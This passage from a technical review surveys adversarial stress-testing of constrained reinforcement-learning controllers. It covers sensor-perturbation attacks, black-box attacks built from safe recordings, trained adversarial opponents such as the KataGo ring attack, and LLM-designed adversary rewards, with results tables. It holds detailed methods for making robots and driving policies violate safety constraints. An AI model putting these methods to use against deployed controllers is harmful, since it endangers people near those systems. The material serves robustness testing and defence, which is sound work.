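This takes about 10 milliseconds. (The published update subtracts the gradient, which would lower the score.)

It matters that step 2 scores the action in the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* also tried searching for the observation with the worst predicted value, which typically worked poorly. That search finds a situation that would be bad if it were real, but the action the policy takes in response may be safe in the true state. For example, a spaceship whose altimeter reads too low will fire its engine early, which wastes fuel but does not cause a crash.

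### Results on six simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues tested a simulated car, a drone and a four-legged robot called Ant. In the Run tasks, a robot earned reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurred cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earned reward for following a circle wider than the permitted region. They trained the policies with a Lagrangian version of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The attacks could change each reading by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other two. These limits are in the units of each robot's observations, so they can't be used to compare how sensitive the robots are.

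The table gives averages over five training seeds with 50 runs each. The "action-change attack", from the 2020 study, makes the policy's choice of action differ as much as possible from normal, without regard to cost.

| Task | Cost: no attack | Cost: random noise | Cost: action-change attack | Cost: maximum-cost attack | Cost: maximum-reward attack | Reward: no attack | Reward: maximum-reward attack |
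|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 184 | 184 | 561 | 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 346 | 359 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 703 | 714 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 447 | 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 707 | 122 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 187 | 232 |

Both new attacks pushed the average cost above the threshold of 5 in every task. A Car-Run episode lasts 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means the car was in violation for most of the run. Random noise alone pushed the cost above the threshold in four of the six tasks. For those policies, sensor errors of that size would be enough to refute a claim of robustness, even without an attacker.

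The maximum-reward attack counted as stealthy in four tasks, but the definition of stealth is generous because it ignores increases in reward. In Car-Run, the attack raised the reward by 64, while the standard deviation without an attack was only 1.1, so anyone checking for unusually good performance would notice it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a two-sided definition would be stricter, but reply that engineers normally set only a lower limit on performance because it is hard to say how good is too good. Ant-Run is a better example of a hidden attack, since the reward rose by less than 2 per cent.

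Policies trained with two other methods, FOCOPS and CVPO, also failed. Under the maximum-cost attack in Car-Run, their average costs were 27 and 23, compared with 184 for the PPO policies. They had also earned less reward before the attack (509 and 530, compared with 561). Reward in this task comes from distance travelled, so the FOCOPS and CVPO policies were probably driving further below the speed limit than the PPO policies.

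### Why attacks on reward often leave cost low

In Car-Run, the action-change attack lowered the reward from 561 to 501, but the average cost also fell, to 0.04. Random noise did far more damage. Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that minimises reward directly, which cut Ant-Run's reward from 703 to 498 and left the cost at 0.03. In the other three tasks they report, the cost was 0, 0 and 1.2.

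This happens because a robot earns reward by running fast or following a wide circle, both of which also bring it close to its limit. An attack that makes it perform badly usually slows it down or keeps it near the middle of the permitted region. The two drone tasks were exceptions, with costs of 48 and 42 under the action-change attack, perhaps because a drone with disrupted controls is less likely to end up somewhere safe.

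Liu and colleagues tried to improve the action-change attack by using it only in the tenth of states with the highest predicted cost. This raised the cost from 4.9 to 21.9 in Car-Circle but lowered it from 48.3 to 1.8 in Drone-Run. The restricted version did more damage in three tasks and less in three. In Car-Run it reached a cost of 3.7, which is below the threshold but still counts as effective under their definition.

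A near-zero cost under an attack borrowed from ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore very weak evidence that a policy will withstand other attacks. The Car-Run policies that withstood the action-change attack reached a cost of 184 under the other two.

### A computed maximum is only a lower bound

In Ant-Run, the attack meant to maximise cost reached a cost of 66, while the attack meant to maximise reward reached a cost of 121 with the same budget. The true maximum cost within that budget is therefore at least about 121, far above what the maximum-cost attack found. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which would be about four standard errors even if the five trained policies were the only independent observations.

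Drone-Circle shows the same thing. The action-change attack, which ignores cost, reached 42, and the maximum-cost attack only 24.

The maximum-reward attack also failed to maximize reward, lowering it from 447 to 296 in Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 in Drone-Circle. An attacker can always leave the readings unchanged, which would have kept the reward at 447 and 707, so an attack that truly maximized reward could not have lowered it.

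The shortfall has several possible causes. The critic predicts future cost assuming that the policy will receive true readings from the next step onwards, but the attack falsifies those readings too. The attack therefore chooses each false reading as if it were the last, rather than as the start of a long series. The critic may also be inaccurate in states that the policy rarely visits, and a successful attack leads the policy into such states. A gradient search can also stop at a local maximum.

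Liu and colleagues suspected that the critics were at fault. They combined the cost and reward objectives in different proportions, but no proportion worked best throughout. In Car-Circle, a mixture of three parts cost to one part reward produced an average cost of 85, more than twice the 39 that the pure maximum-cost attack produced in the main experiment.

Reinforcement learning can search for attacks more thoroughly. The adversary's action is the altered observation, its reward is the cost that follows, and its environment is the simulator and the fixed policy. Liu and colleagues use this framing to prove that a best attack exists and can be deterministic. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) had already trained such an adversary against ordinary policies. In one example, an earlier attack made a robot stop moving, while the learned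 adversary made it move away from its goal. The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the best adversary.

This is close to adaptive stress testing without the likelihood term, and it has the same weakness, since training may settle on a poor solution. It is therefore sensible to run several attacks and report the highest cost any of them reached as a lower bound on the worst case.

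### Attacks without access to the policy

The 2022 attacks need the policy's weights and a critic trained on its behaviour. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs neither. The attacker has 20 recordings of safe runs and a simulator of the same task, and can alter the readings the policy receives during operation, but never inspects the policy's internals or tests inputs on it.

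From these materials, the attacker trains three neural networks:

- A substitute policy, which learns the task in the simulator.
- A constraint score, which learns to tell states in the safe recordings from states that the substitute policy visits. States unlike those in the recordings score high.
- A dynamics model, which predicts the next observation from the present one and an action.

At each step, the attacker looks for a small change to the observation that would make the substitute policy choose an action leading to a high-scoring next state. The attacker then gives the altered observation to the real policy. The method relies on the real policy reacting roughly as the substitute does.

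Fan and colleagues tested one policy on each of five tasks. Four were undefended policies that Liu and colleagues had released, and the fifth drove a car in the MetaDrive simulator. The table gives average costs over 50 runs of up to 300 steps each, or up to 1,001 in MetaDrive.

| Task | Budgets | Cost: no attack | Cost: smallest budget | Cost: largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 256.6 |
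| Drone-Run | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0 | 8.7 | 256.1 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 to 0.20 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 124.8 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.16 | 27.2 | 54.8 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003 to 0.007 | 0.01 | 7.7 | 11.9 |

The black-box attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. In seven of them, it also did more damage than both the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, even though those used the policy's own critics. A true maximum-cost attack would do at least as much damage as any other attack with the same budget, so these seven cases are further evidence that the critic-based attacks do not find the most damaging perturbations.

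The black-box attack can also fall short. In Car-Run at a budget of 0.05, it raised the cost only to 1.9, less than random noise did. Liu and colleagues reached 184 at the same budget on policies trained in the same way. Their runs were shorter and they averaged over five seeds, but this hardly explains such a large difference. A tester using only the black-box attack could have passed this policy.

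Fan and colleagues found that the attack works about as well with recordings of a different policy for the same task. Across 11 pairs of policies, the median cost was 1.03 times what the attack achieved with the target's own recordings. Keeping a deployed policy's logs secret is therefore little protection if recordings of another safe policy are available.

A wider safety margin did help. Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS drove more slowly and incurred no cost at budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20 their cost was between 29 and 68, against 257 for the faster policy. This supports the physical explanation of the weakness, in which their distance from the speed limit protected these policies. The slower policies earned 7 to 15 per cent less reward.

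### When a run ends early

Total cost per run is the natural measure of an attack's damage because the cost threshold applies to it. But a more harmful attack can lower this total, because many simulators end a run when the robot crashes, and no cost is added after that.

In Drone-Circle, Fan and colleagues found that the average total cost fell from 54.8 at a budget of 0.05 to 43.2 at 0.10. But across all the budgets they tried, from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of runs that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent. At 0.264 per step, a run that ends after 100 steps has a total cost of about 26, slightly less than a full 300-step run at the smallest budget. Their main comparison for this task only covers budgets up to 0.05, where total cost is still rising.

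The way a task defines cost can make this worse. In the MetaDrive test, only speeding added cost. Leaving the road or hitting something just ended the run, so an attack that drove the car off the road in the first second would have produced a cost close to zero.

Runs that ended early may also have affected the Drone-Circle results of Liu and colleagues, where the reward fell from 707 to 122 under the maximum-reward attack while the cost reached only 20. They report totals per run, so a shortened run could have a low total cost despite a high cost per step.

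Fan and colleagues recommend reporting total cost together with reward, cost per step and the share of runs that ended early. Cost per step should be the total cost of all runs divided by their total number of steps, because averaging each run's own rate would give a run of ten steps as much weight as one of 300. Random noise of the same size as the attack, tested from the same starting positions, is a useful baseline.

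A physical test used a different remedy, counting every undriven step as a violation. A small wheeled robot drove 300-step segments of an indoor track under a policy trained to exceed its speed limit on no more than 5 per cent of steps. The attack altered the policy's 130 input numbers, most of which were a compressed camera image. This represents an attacker inside the perception software, not one who puts misleading objects in front of the camera.

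| Attack | Segments in which the robot left the track | Average cost (share of 300 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Maximum-cost, with the policy's own critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Black-box attack | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |

Under the black-box attack, the robot lasted a median of 93 steps. Leaving the track at step 93 adds 207 undriven steps, or 69 per cent of a segment, so most of the 65.2 per cent comes from leaving the track rather than speeding. The training constraint covered only speed, and a reward penalty was supposed to keep the robot on the track. The attack thus caused a failure that the cost did not measure, and the researchers saw its full extent only because they chose to count it.

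The maximum-cost attack did worse here even though it had access to the policy's critic. Fan and colleagues found that the critic's estimates hardly varied within the budget and that following them mainly slowed the robot. Because this critic scored states instead of actions, the attack may also have shared the flaw of the 2020 variant, which searched for bad situations rather than bad decisions.

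### Teams of constrained agents

If an attacker can falsify the readings of only some agents in a team, the other agents may compensate. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that accounts for this. It first chooses actions for the compromised agents that lead to a high predicted cost even if the other agents adjust their actions slightly to reduce it. It then searches for false readings, within the perturbation budget, that make the compromised agents take those actions. Like the attacks of 2022, it needs access to the policies and their critics.

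Zhu and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the damage. If the attacker falsifies the readings of $m$ agents for one step, the expected discounted cost rises by at most

$$2m^2 \epsilon L c \left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, $L$ limits how sharply an agent's choice of action can change with its observation, and $c$ limits how much one agent's action can affect the cost. The highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step is $p$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

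The $m^2$ comes from multiplying two limits that each grow with $m$. False readings can shift the team's joint choice of actions by at most $mL\epsilon$, the sum of the shifts for each compromised agent. Changing the actions of $m$ agents can change the predicted cost by at most $m$ times the effect of changing one agent's actions. For an attack that lasts the whole run, the bound has another term that grows with $m^3\epsilon^2$.

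Tripling the number of compromised agents therefore multiplies the one-step bound by nine, while tripling the budget only triples it. Zhu and colleagues take this to suggest that compromising more agents can do more harm than larger perturbations. But an upper bound limits the possible harm without measuring the actual harm, and this one can easily be too loose to be useful. With $L = c = 1$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a budget of 0.06, the bound for three agents is at least 107, but if the cost is at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

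The measured damage grew more slowly. In one simulated task, six agents control two robotic hands that turn objects, and the team incurs a cost of 1 at each step when a particular finger bends too far. The table gives the average cost at a budget of 0.06 for four methods of training constrained teams, under the version of the attack that targets cost.

| Training method | No attack | 1 agent compromised | 2 agents | 3 agents |
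|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

Compromising three agents raised the cost by 1.6 to 3.2 times as much as compromising one. The increase was therefore at most roughly proportional to the number of agents, well below the factor of nine that the bound permits. The attacker picked the agents at random, so a better choice might do more damage.

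With three agents compromised, the MAPPO-Lag team's reward was 627, slightly above the 619 it earned without an attack, so an operator who watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. A maximum-reward attack on one agent raised the same team's reward to 636 without a violation, as the cost stayed at zero. The team evidently had room to improve within its limit, so the guarantee for the maximum-reward attack did not apply.

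For two of the four methods, the optimised attack raised cost about as much as random noise did. Random changes to three agents' readings raised the MACPO team's cost to 128.8, compared with 129.8 under the attack, and the HASAC-Lag team's to 46.9, compared with 46.8. However, reward fell by 5 to 8 per cent under random noise and rose slightly under the attack. For MAPPO-Lag, random noise caused no cost, so a test with noise alone would have missed its vulnerability to the attack.

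With two or three agents compromised, the attack on the WCMASAC team did the most damage at a budget of about 0.06 and less at some larger budgets. Every change allowed at 0.06 is also allowed at 0.08, so the true maximum damage cannot fall as the budget grows. If a tester's curve of cost against budget turns downwards, the search at the larger budget has missed stronger attacks already found at a smaller one. The tester should carry those attacks forward before reporting a worst case.

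## Opponents trained to make a policy fail

An observation attack requires the ability to alter sensor readings before they reach the policy. Another driver cannot do that, but can influence what the sensors detect by braking, drifting towards a lane marking or stopping in an odd place. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to make the policy under test fail in this way, using only moves that any participant could make.

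### How to train an adversarial policy

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, started from games between two simulated robots. The next state of such a game depends on both players' actions, but if the policy under test stays fixed, its action is just one more random event in the opponent's surroundings. From the opponent's side, the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

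$$P_{\text{opp}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

where $b$ is the action of the policy under test. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the opponent. Training requires games against the policy but no access to its weights. In the robot games, the opponent received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing.

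Assuming a fixed policy is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it. An opponent used to test a constrained policy should receive the policy's cost as its reward, because an opponent trained only to lower the policy's reward may leave the cost low, as several observation attacks did.

Unlike an observation attack, the opponent can't change one reading independently of the others, because every reading comes from a real position of its body. But it is less restricted in other ways, since no perturbation budget limits how unusual that position can be, and it has the whole run to lead the policy into situations its training never covered.

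### Robot contests

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which a policy improves by playing against older versions of its opponent. That training took 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Each adversarial policy trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the runner's readings of the blocker's position at typical starting values. The table gives the share of games won by the blocker.

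| Blocker | Runner observes the blocker | Blocker hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner does worse when it cannot see a normal blocker, but it wins almost every game when it cannot see the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker therefore wins by affecting what the runner observes, and it hardly obstructs the runner. The test also shows that the losses were avoidable, because the same runner could win with less information.

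Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games, so an unfamiliar opponent is not enough to cause this failure. Training had to find particular positions that made the runner fail. In a penalty shoot-out, however, random and motionless opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of games against some policies, so an adversary's high win rate there is less impressive.

The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One wrestler fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games against two others, fewer than the best normal opponents won. It did poorly against four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because 15 numbers describe a four-legged opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid's, so the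 adversary has fewer readings to manipulate. Four-legged robots are presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### The attack on KataGo

These robots were far from expert wrestlers, and a stronger policy might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search.

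The adversary also searches ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, whereas a program in self-play predicts its opponent's moves with its own network. This requires being able to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to read its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game and learn slowly, so the researchers started it against an early version of KataGo. They moved to later versions as its win rate rose, and then let KataGo search further ahead.

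The first adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules for computer Go. It induced KataGo to pass, which can end the game, before KataGo had secured its territory under those rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early and repeated the attack. The new adversary exploits a weakness in KataGo's actual play. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Training the adversary took 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The table gives this adversary's results against KataGo without the rule on passing.

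| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. For most of a game, KataGo typically forecast its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. A safety monitor that relied on such forecasts would have raised the alarm too late.

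Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so these low rates understate how widely the weakness occurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server and also beat Leela Zero. Others have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo and two other programs, FineArt and Sai.

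### From a lost game to a broken constraint

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, so its wins over KataGo come from KataGo's avoidable blunders rather than from greater overall skill. This is good evidence that a policy can perform excellently on average and still have a severe weakness, even after training against a determined opponent.

The attack on KataGo is much weaker evidence about a safety constraint, because KataGo had no cost threshold to break. Its losses are also little evidence of how often the weakness matters in ordinary play. People had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the ring strategy. If each loss had a cost of 1 and the threshold limited the average cost over ordinary games, the attack would not have shown a violation.

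That average could change once people knew the trick. A disturbance model built from games played before the attack would have given the ring strategy almost no probability, but human players then began to use it on purpose. An estimate of failure probability depends on the assumption that other participants will keep behaving as they did in the collected data. This assumption is reasonable for wind, but less so for people who can gain by making the policy fail.

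Go also makes failure easy to define, because one player's loss is always the other's gain. Gleave and colleagues chose such games deliberately, noting that in a cooperative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable.

### Road users that follow rules

Qin and colleagues deal with this by ranking the rules that an adversarial road user must obey, as in their cruise-control test. In another test, a car driven by a hand-written controller follows an adversarial car towards a yellow traffic light that will turn red in two seconds. The adversary may not reverse or run the red light. It kept to these rules and learned to clear the junction while the light was still yellow, leading the follower in. The follower's controller braked too late, and the car was in the junction when the light turned red. This happened in about 60 per cent of episodes after 162 episodes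 of training.

In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) used a simple chase game to test whether developers could reuse a trained opponent after changing the controller. They trained a pursuer on a 4 × 4 grid against an evader that moved two squares at a time. It caught the evader from 68 per cent of starting positions, compared with about 10 per cent for random pursuers. Without retraining, it succeeded from 72.5 per cent when the evader moved four squares at a time, and from 70 per cent on a 5 × 5 grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, it succeeded from only 9 per cent. That was still far better than a random pursuer's 0.3 per cent, but too low for the pursuer to be a good test of the evader.

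A theorem gives conditions under which a violation found from one starting position carries over to another. The adversary receives its reward only at the last step, $T$, so a violation of size $\tau$ is worth $\gamma^T \tau$ at the start, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the adversary's estimated value differs by at most $\beta$ between the two starts, and its estimates are within $\alpha$ of the best achievable value, the violation from the new start is at least

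$$\tau - \frac{2\alpha + \beta}{\gamma^T}.$$

The error $\alpha$ counts twice because the estimate may be wrong at both starts. Qin and colleagues checked the formula on the cruise controller, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 20$.

| Largest difference in value, $\beta$ | Predicted minimum violation | Starts tested | Starts that led to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 1,225 | 1,192 (97.3%) |
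| 0.2 | −0.089 | 1,633 | 1,565 (95.8%) |
| 0.5 | −0.455 | 1,883 | 1,565 (83.1%) |
| 1 | −1.067 | 3,159 | 1,565 (49.5%) |
| 2 | −2.289 | 3,571 | 1,565 (43.8%) |

They conclude that the results agree with the theorem because the average violation exceeds the predicted minimum in every row. But the theorem applies to each start, not to the average. The predicted minimum in the first row is positive, so all 1,225 starts should have led to a violation, but 33 did not. One of the theorem's assumptions must therefore have failed, most likely the assumption that training had brought the adversary within $\alpha$ of the best achievable value.

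The estimates still help locate failures. The number of successful starts stays at 1,565 from the second row down. If each row includes the starts in the row above, almost every start within 0.2 of the original value led to a violation, and none of the other 1,938 did.

A second theorem covers changes to the controller. For example, if the original violation was by 1 metre, and the modified system always stays within half a metre of the original when the adversary acts in the same way, the violation will recur. Developers could therefore run a stored adversary as a quick check before accepting a small software change. Passing this check shows only that the new version withstands that adversary. In Go, an adversary trained to beat an early version of KataGo did poorly against later versions, but a newly trained one beat them easily.

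### Rewards written by language models

Someone still has to write the rules and the reward. In *AED*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o for much of this work. They asked it for opponents that would cause one of three types of accident: a crash during a left lane change, a crash during a right one, or a rear-end collision. An accident counted only if the tested car was responsible.

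For each type of accident, the language model writes a description, the conditions under which the tested car is to blame, and code for several reward functions. The researchers train an opponent with each reward, and a person picks the best reward after reviewing the results and videos. In one case, the chosen reward checked that the tested car had been changing lanes to the left and limited how sharply the opponents could steer and accelerate.

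Even so, 62 per cent of the accidents it produced were not the tested car's fault. Qiu and colleagues then trained a second reward model to score the intended accidents above all others, and used both rewards to retrain the opponents. Accidents of the intended type, with the tested car at fault, rose to 89 per cent.

The policy in that case was trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the policy's full motorway results as the share of runs that ended in each type of accident with the tested car at fault. The hand-written reward comes from an earlier method called VDARS.

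| Accident type | Opponents | Hand-written reward | Language model's reward | With second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane change | 2 | 26% | 74% | 90% |
| Left lane change | 3 | 58% | 32% | 89% |
| Right lane change | 2 | 0% | 91% | 100% |
| Right lane change | 3 | 0% | 11% | 12% |
| Rear-end | 2 | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| Rear-end | 3 | 0% | 36% | 55% |

The comparison gives the language model an advantage, because its opponents trained for one type of accident at a time, while the hand-written reward had to cover all three. The hand-written reward's rates should therefore be added, which gives 28 per cent with two opponents and 58 per cent with three. The language model's rewards still did better for most types of accident. On a roundabout, opponents trained with them caused the intended accident in at most 22 per cent of runs against this policy, and against the other tested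 policies the hand-written reward sometimes did better.

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to design the opponents' rewards without human involvement. One copy of the model writes four candidate rewards, and another compares the opponents trained on them and picks the best. The winner and its training record are included in the next request, and four rounds were enough. For sumo wrestling, the final reward included points for staying upright and for unbalancing the other wrestler, with more weight on attack as the win rate rose.

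They then trained the opponent further at critical moments, when a random action by the policy under test would harm that policy most. At these moments, the opponent earned extra reward for moves that changed the policy's observations slightly but its next action a lot. This resembles an observation attack carried out through ordinary movement.

| Task | Win-or-lose reward | Language model's reward | With critical moments |
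|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Penalty shoot-out | 68% | 87% | 91% |
| Motorway merge | 33% | 53% | 60% |
| Motorway exit | 28% | 51% | 55% |
| Motorway cut-in | 27% | 51% | 54% |

The gains may be smaller than they look. Gleave and colleagues used the win-or-lose reward, and their best adversary won 86 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass, about as many as the new method. In a separate test on the motorway tasks, the policies failed in 39 to 43 per cent of runs when nobody interfered with their actions. If they faced ordinary traffic in those runs, much of the 54 to 60 per cent failure rate would have occurred without an adversary. Jiang and colleagues also did not check who was at fault on the motorway.

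Language models can play other roles in the search. In *LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025), they choose which road user should attack, and an optimiser then computes the attacker's path. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses one language model to write whole crash scenarios and a second to revise the strategy when the first stops finding new failures.

### When a failure counts against the policy

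Rules on the opponent do not fully determine whether the tested car is at fault in a crash. An opponent that obeys every traffic law can still cause an unavoidable crash, for example by merging just as the tested car speeds up. Illegal driving can also expose a real fault in the tested car. If the opponent runs a red light in plain view and the tested car has ample time to stop, a collision is worth investigating.

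Some tests assign fault from the positions and speeds at the moment of contact. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, holds the tested car responsible if it drives into a stationary car or closes in on a vehicle ahead. The tested car is not responsible if it is standing still, or if another vehicle hits it from behind while it is keeping its lane. Contact with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user always counts against the tested car.

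This takes little computation, but it doesn't account for how the situation arose. If an opponent merges 5 metres ahead while travelling 10 metres per second more slowly than the tested car, the gap closes in half a second, before most drivers could begin to brake. The tested car is still at fault under the rule because it hit a vehicle ahead. Applied literally, the rule on vulnerable road users would also put the car at fault in the stress tests where a pedestrian walked into it after it had stopped.

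The alternative is to ask whether a competent driver would have crashed in the same situation. The hidden-blocker test and the amateur Go players serve a similar purpose, since both show that the opponent was beatable. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to driving. A UN regulation on automated driving, R157, describes a "careful and competent driver", and several mathematical models specify how quickly and how hard that driver brakes. If the modelled driver would have avoided the collision, the tested car is at fault.

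Xiao and colleagues built this standard into the opponent's training, so that it seeks avoidable collisions. At each step, their method also scores the surrounding vehicles and can switch the attacker to one in a better position, and it did so in 12 to 16 per cent of runs. On recorded city traffic, with a learned planner driving the tested car, the main driver model would have avoided 88.7 per cent of the collisions. With the best rival method, the share was about half that. Their method's share stayed at 86 per cent or above when the researchers replaced the planner without retraining the opponent.

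Whether a collision counts as avoidable can depend on which driver model the tester chooses. A Japanese model would have avoided 79.7 per cent of the same collisions, and a model based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rules used in some stress-testing rewards, would have avoided 97.1 per cent. All three models would have avoided the crash in 73.8 per cent of cases, and none would have in 2.2 per cent. The models disagree on the remaining 24 per cent.

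These models avoid collisions by braking, so they are a poor standard where a good driver might steer. Under the main model, 57.5 per cent of collisions on a roundabout were avoidable, compared with 76.4 per cent on a motorway. Steering may have prevented some of the roundabout collisions classed as unavoidable. The classification can also depend on whether the opponent repeats its recorded path or reacts to the careful driver, because a reactive opponent might find a way to hit that driver too.

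Whether a policy was at fault for a collision affects what engineers should repair, but the usual average-cost constraint does not account for fault. If every collision has a cost of 1, an unavoidable collision adds as much to the average as an avoidable one. A designer who wants to exclude unavoidable collisions has to build the fault test into the cost before training. Otherwise, the policy learns to limit all collisions, while the tester counts only the avoidable ones.

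A cost of 1 per collision also does not reflect severity. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tested several driving policies against adversarial traffic. One of them, BITS, failed in 26 per cent of runs, less often than a rule-based planner or the Intelligent Driver Model. But its collisions happened at a relative speed of almost 20 metres per second, about ten times the speed in the other two policies' collisions.

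## Training a policy against its adversary

The obvious fix for a policy that fails against an adversary is to train it against that adversary. The adversary has to keep learning too, because a policy can overfit to one that never changes. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) therefore alternates between training the policy and training the adversary. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) for simulated robots that had to cope with conditions missing from their training, such as a heavier body or a more slippery floor.

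### The game and its original results

Nobody can list every way in which the real world will differ from a simulator. Pinto and colleagues instead treated each difference as an extra force on the robot. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force on the foot that opposes its motion. An adversary $\bar\pi$ chooses the forces, and the policy $\pi$ and the adversary play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

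$$\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t, \bar a_t)\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the policy's action and $\bar a_t$ the adversary's. Training goes as follows:

1. Start with random networks for both sides.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the policy to raise the total reward.
3. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary to lower the same total.
4. Return to step 2 until neither side improves.

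The designer decides where the adversary may push and how hard. The adversary could push the torso and both feet of a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, but only the foot of a one-legged hopper. A stronger adversary trains the policy for rarer and worse runs. If the adversary has no strength, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The adversary learned some pushes that were cleverer than the obvious ones. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, when the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay under it. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

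Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 without. With no disturbance, the RARL policies had a higher average reward in four of the five tasks, and the fifth was too easy to show a difference. The best RARL policy for HalfCheetah had a reward of 5,444, compared with 5,093 for the best policy trained without RARL, although for two other robots the best policies were about equal. RARL policies also kept more of their reward when the researchers changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground. These results measure only reward, and a policy that keeps its reward under disturbance may still violate a constraint such as a speed limit.

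### Unstable training and adversaries that are too strong

Alternating training can cycle. Suppose a drone cannot sense the wind and stays steady only if it leans into the wind. The adversary blows from the left until the policy learns to lean left, then from the right until the policy learns to lean right, and the cycle repeats. The final policy therefore depends on when training stops. The game has a stable solution, in which both sides choose between left and right at random, but alternating updates may circle it without reaching it.

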